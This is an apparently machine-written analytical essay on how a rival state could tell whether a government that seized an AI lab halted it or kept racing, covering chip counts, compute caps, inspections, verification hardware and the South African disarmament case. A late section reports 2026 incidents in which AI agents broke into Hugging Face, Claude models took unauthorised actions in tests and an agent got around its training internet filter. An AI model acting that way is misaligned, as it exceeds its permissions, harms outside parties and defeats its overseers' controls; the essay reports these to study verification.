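The idle chips are another concern. The AI Futures Project's plan would let the world's stock of chips grow while restricting research into better methods. Its researchers report that Tom Davidson criticises this, calling the extra chips "dry tinder" because developers could quickly turn them to dangerous research if the rules collapsed. A seized lab that stopped training but kept its data centres full of chips would pose the same risk.

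### Signs of a lasting halt

The most direct sign that the lab was seized to stop it would be a large site that stayed cold. Many chips need more power and cooling than a small site can supply, so the government could not easily move the work elsewhere unnoticed. Workers could also disconnect the site from the grid or remove its cooling equipment. Satellites can photograph these changes, and reversing them would take time. A site that was cold for only a few weeks would be much weaker evidence, since the government might only be replacing the chips.

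Unfinished buildings also provide evidence. Epoch's researchers saw from satellite images that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Microsoft paused without being seized, so a rival would need to know how often construction stops for commercial reasons. If work stopped at all of a lab's sites within a month of a takeover, a commercial explanation would be much less likely.

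The rival could probably learn more from cancelled chip orders than from anything else it could see. On Epoch's figures, servers and networks cost about $26 billion per gigawatt. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory those chips need. An order of that size could hardly be cancelled without affecting the suppliers' sales forecasts. A racing government would be very reluctant to cancel because it would lose its place in the queue to other buyers.

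However, the chips would still exist, so the rival would have to find out who bought them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the Defense Production Act appears to let an American president control the distribution of essential supplies, which could give a government project most of the country's chips without nationalising any companies. The government might therefore recover the chips within weeks if they were sold to a cloud company in Virginia, but recovery would be much harder if they were sold to hundreds of customers in other countries.

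A lab also needs researchers. If they took jobs in medicine or finance, the rival could see this in conference programmes and online profiles. If they all vanished from public view together, that would be weak evidence of a race, since a government that had seized the lab to stop it might hide them too. A lack of new models would be little evidence of a halt, because a racing government might keep its best model to itself.

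The table gives rough probabilities for each observation during the six months after a takeover. They are judgments made for illustration.

| What the rival sees | Chance under a safety seizure | Chance under a race seizure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the lab's data centres stay busy | 90% | 99% | 0.9 |
| The lab releases no new model | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| The largest sites go cold for at least a month | 50% | 25% | 2 |
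| Chips go to civilian customers at home | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Construction stops at all unfinished sites | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| The largest sites stay cold for all six months | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Most researchers take unrelated jobs | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| The government cancels its chip orders and places no new ones | 50% | 5% | 10 |

The rival could not simply multiply these ratios together, because the pieces of evidence are not independent. A government that had cancelled its chip orders, for example, would have no reason to finish the buildings meant for those chips.

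### What a compute cap has to specify

A compute cap could let a government continue some AI research while ruling out the largest training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. But a pledge to train nothing above 10²⁵ FLOP leaves out most of what a rival needs to know.

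| What the government must publish | Why the limit means little without it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The limit for one run | The rival cannot tell whether the limit rules out the next model | Only whether the known sites could exceed it |
| The total number of chips held | The government could do many permitted runs at once | A rough total, from power use and chip sales |
| What counts as one run | The government could divide a large run into several small ones | Only whether the definition has gaps |
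| What happens to surplus chips | The government could put them back to work within days | Whether sites are cold, and some large sales |

The definition of a run matters because developers rarely train a model only once. They may continue from old weights, add months of reinforcement learning, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one. A cap that covered only the first stage would miss a growing share of the training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted an international agreement for MIRI, therefore propose separate limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model and 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing one. They would also monitor every run above 10²² FLOP and any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

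Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals, one with a strict limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and two with strict limits of 10²⁷. The highest of the four limits is a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of limit greatly affects what an outsider can check. The next table shows how long a run of each size would take, assuming for illustration that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical top speed.

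| Limit for one run | Time on 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | Time at a site the size of Prometheus, if it used only H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 days | 15 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 15 days | 2.6 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 years | 11 days |

A rival could check the highest limit reasonably well from outside. A site too small for satellites to find reliably would need years to break it, so the rival could concentrate on large sites. That would not work for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a 10 MW site could exceed it over a weekend. A government that kept a site like Prometheus running could break any of these limits in less than two weeks, and the rival would see only that the data centre was busy.

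A cap on the total number of chips is therefore more useful than a limit on each run, because outsiders can estimate the total from power use and purchases, and the cap restricts all of the government's work together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that records from suppliers of other data centre parts could also help reveal hidden clusters. Outside estimates would still be too imprecise to catch a small breach. If a government declared 500,000 chips and the rival's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4, the rival could not tell whether the government really had 400,000 or 650,000, but it would be able to detect two million. Checks on individual runs would need inspectors or devices on the chips.

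### How better algorithms erode a cap

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so a fixed cap becomes looser each year. Effective compute is the amount of computing the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year, a fixed cap permits 9 times the original effective compute after two years. At 6 times a year, it permits 36 times as much, so a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the government announced the cap.

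| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | After three years | Where a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP must be after two years to allow no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 36 times | 216 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |

Nobody knows the right rate. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times. They studied models from 2012 to 2023, before reinforcement learning took up much of developers' computing, and measured how well the models predicted text. Progress in a dangerous skill such as hacking could be faster or slower.

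The cap might also change the rate of algorithmic progress. One commenter in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates that about 90% of this progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, a lab restricted to small runs would improve its methods more slowly than in the table. Another commenter fears that researchers will find a fundamentally better algorithm that needs only modest hardware, which could suddenly make a cap useless. Once the lab stopped publishing its research, an outsider would have trouble telling which was happening.

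These doubts favour a cap that falls over time on a published schedule, with regular reviews. A schedule based on the wrong rate would still help. If the cap fell to a third each year while algorithms became 6 times more efficient, effective compute after two years would be 4 times its original level, instead of the 36 times it would reach under a fixed cap. If the cap fell to a sixth each year while algorithms became only 3 times more efficient, effective compute would drop to a quarter of its original level after two years, and the government would have banned some harmless research.

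A compute cap becomes harder to check as it is lowered, because smaller sites can then break it and there are many more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of enforcement, such as tracking new chips. A rival could therefore be fairly sure that a high cap was holding, but unsure about a cap low enough to be much of a restraint.

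One way around this is to reduce the number of chips as well as the compute limit for each run. The AI Futures Project prefers to restrict research and let the supply of chips grow, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Some of its readers would rather restrict chips and accept that algorithms will improve. Whichever plan is safer, a rival can count chips far better than it can observe research. A government that restrained its researchers but kept buying chips would appear to be racing.

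A compute limit on a single training run would, by itself, do little to show whether a government seized the lab to stop it or to win a race. Perhaps 60% of governments that wanted to stop the lab would publish one, as would 40% of those that wanted to race, a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the government also declared a total number of chips that matched outside estimates, the figures might be 40% and 10%, a ratio of 4. If the limit fell each year and the stock of chips visibly shrank, they might be 30% and 5%, a ratio of 6. Most governments that wanted to stop the lab would probably not go that far, so the absence of such a cap would not be strong evidence of a race.

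## What inspection offers can prove

A rival can count another country's data centres without permission, but it needs that country's cooperation to find out what the chips inside are doing. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) distinguishes checks that need little or no access, those that the suspected state has to approve, and those that rely on rules for advanced hardware. A government that had seized an AI lab could approve visits within days, and its offer would give the rival some evidence before any visit took place.

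### When an offer is a risk

A racing government that offers inspections is gambling that its rival will say no.

Suppose a racing government gains 10 by looking cooperative if the rival refuses its offer of inspection, and loses 40 if the rival accepts and exposes the project. If the chance of acceptance is q, the offer is worth 10(1 − q) − 40q, which is positive only when q is below 20%. A government that had really halted would have no project to expose. Even if it lost 5 from secrets leaked during a visit, it would gain from making the offer whether or not the rival accepted. When q is above 20%, only the government that had halted would make the offer, so the rival would learn something from the offer even if it turned it down.

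A rival that wants to learn from inspection offers should therefore look ready to accept them, for instance by training inspectors and saying publicly that it would send them.

An offer's value as evidence also depends on its terms. A government can attach a condition that it knows the rival will reject. Gorbachev's 1985 offer required the United States to join a testing halt that Reagan had already refused. A government can also limit visits to sites it has chosen, after moving the secret work elsewhere. The probabilities below are invented, but they show how much the terms could matter.

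| What the government does | Chance under a safety seizure | Chance under a race seizure | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers visits to sites it chooses | 70% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Offers visits to any site if the rival first opens its own military data centres | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Offers visits to any of the lab's sites at two days' notice, expecting a refusal | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Makes the same offer, expecting the rival to accept | 40% | 8% | 5 |
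| Admits inspectors and lets them go where they ask | 36% | 3% | 12 |

Refusals are harder to interpret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, notes that inspectors could presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption is reasonable when the state has agreed to inspections, but a government that has just seized a lab may not have agreed to any.

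Iraq shows how refusing inspection can mislead. According to research cited in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. The United States invaded in 2003, largely because it believed he was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles.

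### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the work of checking a state's large-scale computing into four tasks. Inspectors have to show that:

1. the state's account of what its chips did is accurate,
2. that work obeyed the rules,
3. the chips at known sites did no other large-scale work, and
4. there are no hidden sites.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation of each of the first three requirements but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, the state would build a hidden site. Raising the 90% chances to 99% would therefore barely help.

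How hard a halt is to verify also depends on what kind of halt it is. If the government has switched off all the lab's chips, inspectors only have to confirm that they are off. If it has kept existing models in service, inspectors must confirm that the chips still running are not being used for training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that it helps to know what the trained models can do, so a rival might also ask to test any model that stayed in use.

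### Checking the chips at known sites

Talking to the staff is the quickest method. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. This would make it harder to silence anyone who wants to report a violation. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a government that had taken over a lab could assign secret work to a small, loyal team isolated from everyone else. That team could shrink as AI systems took over more of the research.

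Inspectors could check computing directly by combining power meters with a method called proof-of-learning. The lab keeps records of its work, including regular copies of any model in training. Inspectors pick segments at random, repeat them on chips they have secured, and see whether they get roughly the same result. If a tenth of the segments were false and inspectors repeated 30, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. They would use the meter readings to check whether the declared work accounted for the electricity used.

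If the meters could miss 5% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100 chips, the government could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips without detection, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. With enough skill, it might also forge records that pass the repeat test, a problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between servers, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Inspectors could see all the traffic between chips only if manufacturers redesigned the equipment next to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world instead. Its "Secure Gateway Device", a schematic design, would miss messages that stayed inside the cluster, but it might expose reinforcement learning that a lab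 had split between two data centres.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the work without showing it to inspectors. Equipment in the lab's data centre turns each batch of data into a short string, called a cryptographic commitment. The string does not reveal the data, but different data would produce a different string. The lab later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data match the string, run the rival's tests and release only the result.

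The most ambitious schemes would make the chips enforce the rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place secure devices alongside AI chips, inside a case that nobody could open undetected. The devices would check the chips' work and block anything forbidden. Chips could also need a licence that expires, so a hidden cluster would stop working unless somebody renewed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places FlexHEG claims, proof of training and hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

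Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Harack and colleagues think it could be rolled out quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's related security technologies in 2024.

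China would have a further reason to distrust these features because an American company, Nvidia, designs many of the chips. A government willing to seize a lab might also order Nvidia to install a back door. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

| Check | What an inspector would see | What it could show | How soon it could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Staff, in private | Any violation the staff know about | Weeks |
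| Seals and cameras on idle chips | Unbroken seals and continuous video | Those chips did not run | Weeks |
| Power meters and repeated work | Electricity records and test results | Known chips did little undeclared work | Months for the first devices, longer for reliable methods |
| Network equipment and a neutral data centre | Commitments and a verdict | The declared work obeyed the rules | A few years |
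| New guarantees built into chips | Intact cases and signed records | Even hidden chips could not do forbidden work | Several years |

The times for interviews and seals are rough judgments. Harack and colleagues think developers could design and install some verification devices outside the chips within months, but new chips would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing. They judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. A rival that expected a decisive lead within months would have to rely mainly on interviews and seals.

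Governments could practise inspections while enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video walkthroughs in which an auditor directs someone on site through a data centre to confirm where restricted chips are. A government could offer its rival a similar tour on the first day of a halt, though the rival would see only the rooms it knew to ask for.

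### The sites nobody has declared

Inspectors can visit a declared building to check whether it follows a rule, but no single visit can show that there are no undeclared buildings. Harack and colleagues describe three ways to reduce this problem. Inspectors start from a detailed declaration, intelligence agencies look for omissions, and both account for something that a cheat would need.

Chips are suitable for this because factories make a finite number. If sales records are complete and show that a country received a million chips, and inspectors have found 940,000, at most 60,000 are missing. Some will have broken, so inspectors would need to see the discarded chips too. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

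That would work better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, which would be enough for a very large hidden project if one government had gathered them. Weights are even harder to account for. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show that nobody has copied a piece of data.

### What inspectors might learn

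In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman explain why states often fail to agree on limits that would save them both money. An inspection that reveals enough to reassure the rival may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. Inspections could be scored from 0 to 100 by how much they reveal. If the rival needs a score of at least 60 to trust the government, and the government cannot safely go above 40, they will not agree, even if both want to.

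Katzke and Futerman argue that this trade-off is milder for superintelligence. They draw on work by Vaynman and Volpe, who found that arms control is easier when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not deeply embedded in a country's army and economy. AI in general meets neither condition. A superintelligence project might meet both, because it would stand out from civilian AI and nobody would yet depend on what it was building. Governments could also keep its training clusters away from military computers. They add that states should accept a fairly high risk of revealing secrets because the benefits of an agreement would be so large.

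The argument is weaker if the seized lab's models are already in wide use. Patell and Guest note that the American government has awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI. Inspectors examining a busy cluster might come across that work. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

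Inspectors could also learn how to build better models, because they may need to examine a training run's code and data to check it. Counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to make one. Limits on what inspectors can take away protect weights better than ideas. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes, far too much to copy by hand, while a method that halves the cost of training might fit on one page.

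The risk that inspections leak secrets weakens the argument that high stakes would make governments more willing to accept them. If superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, reassurance would be more valuable, but a leaked method for building it would also do more damage.

An inspection gives away only what the rival doesn't already know. Harack and colleagues point out that there is no trade-off between verification and secrecy if spies have already discovered everything inspectors would see. A lab with poor security might lose little by admitting inspectors, although a government that had tightened security after the takeover would have newer secrets to protect. The trade-off is smallest when the lab has shut down completely, because inspectors can confirm that chips are off without seeing any code.

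### Ways to reveal less

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. Until those tools are ready, a government would have to rely on simpler arrangements.

A government may trust neutral inspectors more than a rival's own staff not to steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But Baker and colleagues warn that an independent body could take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

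Reciprocal visits would let the halted government see whether its rival was racing, and either side could respond to spying by expelling the other's inspectors. The exchange would still be unequal if one country's lab was far ahead, because its inspectors would have less to learn. A government that mainly wanted to prevent an attack should not make its own openness depend on the rival's, since the rival might refuse again for the same reasons.

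Sealing the chips avoids much of the danger. Workers disconnect the racks, and inspectors attach seals and cameras, then return at random times to check them. If the government had secretly replaced 20 of 1,000 racks with empty ones, inspectors who opened 100 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. They would learn how many chips the lab had, but nothing about how it trained its models. The government could still break the seals, and the rival would then have to respond before the government could reconnect the chips and finish a training run.

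Sending the chips abroad would lengthen that delay. Even if the deposit were too small for the risk of losing it to deter a government from racing, it could still serve as what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival. It would do so if it left too few chips at home to pose that threat.

Suppose a lab had 500,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. If the government deposited 450,000 of them in a third country, the remaining 50,000 would need almost ten months. The rival could count the deposited chips without entering the lab's country. The government would also have to give up remote access to those chips and limit new purchases, since otherwise it could replace them with fewer, faster ones. The host country would need to resist pressure from both governments and refrain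 from using the chips itself. Patell and Guest list such escrow arrangements among their speculative mechanisms.

### South Africa's dismantled bombs

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which nuclear inspection methods could be applied to AI. One of the hardest tests of those methods was in South Africa, where inspectors had to confirm that a secret weapons programme had ended.

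In early 1990, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the destruction of South Africa's six nuclear bombs and a partly built seventh. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. When IAEA inspectors arrived that November, workers had already taken the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. The government gave the inspectors a list of its nuclear sites and materials without mentioning the bombs.

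The inspectors judged whether the list was complete by reconstructing how much bomb-grade uranium the country could have made. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, which had separated out uranium-235, the rare form that bombs need. They also measured the remaining uranium, including what was in the plant's waste.

The calculation compares the uranium-235 that entered the plant with the amount in its products and waste. Natural uranium is about 0.71% uranium-235, so 100 tonnes contain 710 kg. If the waste holds 400 kg, the products should hold the other 310 kg. But a 5% error in measuring the waste would be 20 kg, more than a third of what one South African bomb contained. In the inspectors' first calculations, the amounts did not match. After further work on the records and the waste, the IAEA found the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could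 have produced.

De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. The IAEA then sent a team that included nuclear weapons experts, and South Africa let them go anywhere at any time, "within reason". They visited the former weapons buildings, checked the dismantling records against the uranium, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The team found no sign that any working weapons parts remained.

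The delay damaged trust in the government. Inspectors had checked the uranium for 16 months before the government told them what it had been for, and then they had to return with different questions. The African National Congress, soon to govern the country, suspected that officials were hiding some of the material. The government had also destroyed the weapons designs and many other papers before the announcement, so nobody could fully check its account of the programme. De Klerk said that no other country had supplied materials or technology, but evidence later emerged that Israel had provided tritium, a material that can boost a bomb's power. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

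Inspectors could be more certain that South Africa's bombs were gone than of why de Klerk had given them up. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region was fading, the government wanted to end its isolation, and some officials may not have wanted a black-majority government to inherit the weapons. South Africa's neighbours were safer whatever the motive. Similarly, a rival state might call off an attack once inspectors had confirmed that a lab's chips were sealed, even if it still doubted the motive for the seizure.

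The inspectors in South Africa had advantages they would lack at an AI lab. Enriched uranium, unlike an AI model, can't be copied, and no rival was deciding within weeks whether to attack. The closest equivalent to the plant's records would be the lab's logs of electricity use, chip deliveries and training runs. A government that wanted others to believe it had stopped should preserve those logs, declare any secret military work at the start, and bring in inspectors before it dismantled anything.

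## How pauses and withheld models were read in 2026

No government seized an AI lab in 2026, so nobody has yet seen how a rival would judge a lab that the state had stopped. But several American companies paused training or held back finished models that year, and Chinese officials, newspapers and analysts said publicly how they interpreted these moves. Private companies made these decisions while the American government was promising to win the race. A halt ordered by a government would be a much larger event, but a rival would probably approach it with many of the same suspicions.

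### What the companies held back

The pauses began after AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, attacked outsiders during tests. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

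*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then became the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before going back.

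OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around the filter meant to restrict its internet access during training. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models*. Later that month it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

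On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced further steps. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

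| Company and month | What it held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards | An agent that got round its internet filter |
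| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Doubts about the model's behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and more reliable behaviour |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to develop its successors | 14 days after training | Time for people to study the model |

The pauses that followed incidents are weak evidence that companies wanted to slow down. Even a company racing as fast as it could would stop training agents that attacked strangers, because it could hardly sell them and might face lawsuits. Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence because, according to Amodei, nothing forced it.

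Amodei called that six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be 12% to 23% of such a lead over China.

The real loss was probably smaller. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, so its methods could improve in the meantime. If training efficiency triples each year, a 60-day run that starts six weeks late takes about seven fewer days, so the model is finished about five weeks late instead of six.

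The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If new frontier models arrived that often, developers could never use their newest model to build the next one under a 60-day wait, but they could do so most of the time under a 14-day wait.

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it doesn't necessarily lose capability. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A rival government would care more about whether the company's own researchers could use the model during those months. In November Anthropic limited internal use of one model while testing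 continued, which is closer to giving up capability than keeping a product off the market is.

### Who could confirm the pauses

Outsiders could check very little of this. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody will see pretraining start in January. Satellites would not help much, because the chips would be running other work.

The best confirmation of Anthropic's delay came from a disclosure covered by securities law. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and in its prospectus of 26 October it told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining for more than a month. Tech Trenches scorns the delay but accepts that something changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A government that took over the whole company would remove this check, since no outside shareholders would be left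 to inform.

Independent researchers at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control, published reports on the Hugging Face attack in August. The reports helped to establish what the agents had done in July, but the public had mainly OpenAI's word that it then stopped training in August.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a more lasting arrangement in which each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify the company's safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called the arrangement the key step in making any slowdown verifiable. Anthropic committed to it at once, and OpenAI promised to do the same.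 In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi writes that the access has so far fallen short of the promise. He credits both companies for letting evaluators in, but says they have intellectual property to protect and find full access expensive and annoying. A state inspecting a seized lab would face a worse version of this problem, because the lab would be hiding its methods from a foreign power.

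At Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers believed much of the increase came from AI's help with the work. The published finding was awkward for Anthropic, and evaluators who publish such findings are more believable when they later confirm a pause.

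But the estimate also gives a rival reason to discount the slowdown. At double the speed, a company that stopped for six weeks each year would still make far more progress than it had the year before. It would also give up about as much progress during those six weeks as it would have made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

Some American critics don't accept that the evaluators are independent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the evaluators belong to a network that Anthropic's founders and investors fund and influence. A Chinese analyst could have a similar doubt without accepting that charge, since the evaluators are mostly Americans chosen by the company.

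If a government seized a lab but let such evaluators stay and publish, that would be evidence that it wasn't racing, because a racing government would want to avoid that risk. Sending them away would be weaker evidence of a race, because a government worried about stolen weights might also remove outsiders.

### Caution, marketing or a closed club

People in the West disagreed about Anthropic's motive even though they could read the same essay. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, took the delay as sincere because it came with other sacrifices. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI. RogerDearnaley also saw no contradiction in a company asking for a general slowdown while refusing to stop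 alone, if it believed its rivals would be less careful.

Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. American critics had made almost the same objection to Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985. The suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic had released two new models three weeks before the announcement. The objection will be harder to sustain if the company extends the delay well beyond January, as Amodei says it will if progress on safety is too slow.

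A third commenter, Afterimage, did not expect Amodei to fake a pause yet, because doing so now would sacrifice the company's reputation for a small gain. A few months before superintelligence, the gain could be enormous. Yoder describes the same problem with rising states, which have good reason to behave well until they are strong. A rival could therefore believe that every pause in 2026 was real and still doubt one made shortly before superintelligence.

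Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement. If the announcement itself raised the price, a company with no interest in safety would have been just as willing to make it.

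Others thought that Anthropic wanted to hold back its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that the established labs could shut out newcomers by writing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers this objection, though a small company that grew would become subject to it.

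Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A Chinese official trying to judge whether American AI was slowing down would have had to weigh those releases against one company's postponed training run. If a government took over a single lab, a rival state would face the same doubt unless that government also restrained the other labs.

### How Beijing and Chinese analysts responded

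Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September. By Monday, the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times had called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry criticised his call for continued limits on chip sales the same day. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that stirring up fear and confrontation would only obstruct global governance of AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تهاجم دعوات إبطاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

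If Beijing responded to a seizure as quickly, it would have a public position before any inspector could arrive. The experiments on group decisions suggest that such first judgments are hard to change.

The essay gave Chinese readers plenty to object to. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, alongside his call for slower AI development, Amodei urged the American government to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction: Amodei admitted that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation, yet he wanted to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American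 lead.

China Daily, another state newspaper, said the companies wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It likened their proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Le Pogam's complaint was similar, though he was worried about start-ups rather than China.

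Some of this criticism rested on evidence. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) looked at what the companies were doing besides calling for a slowdown, and found them accelerating on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares. Signalling theory also recommends checking statements against actions. By this test, the reporters should have changed their minds if the companies had cancelled chip orders.

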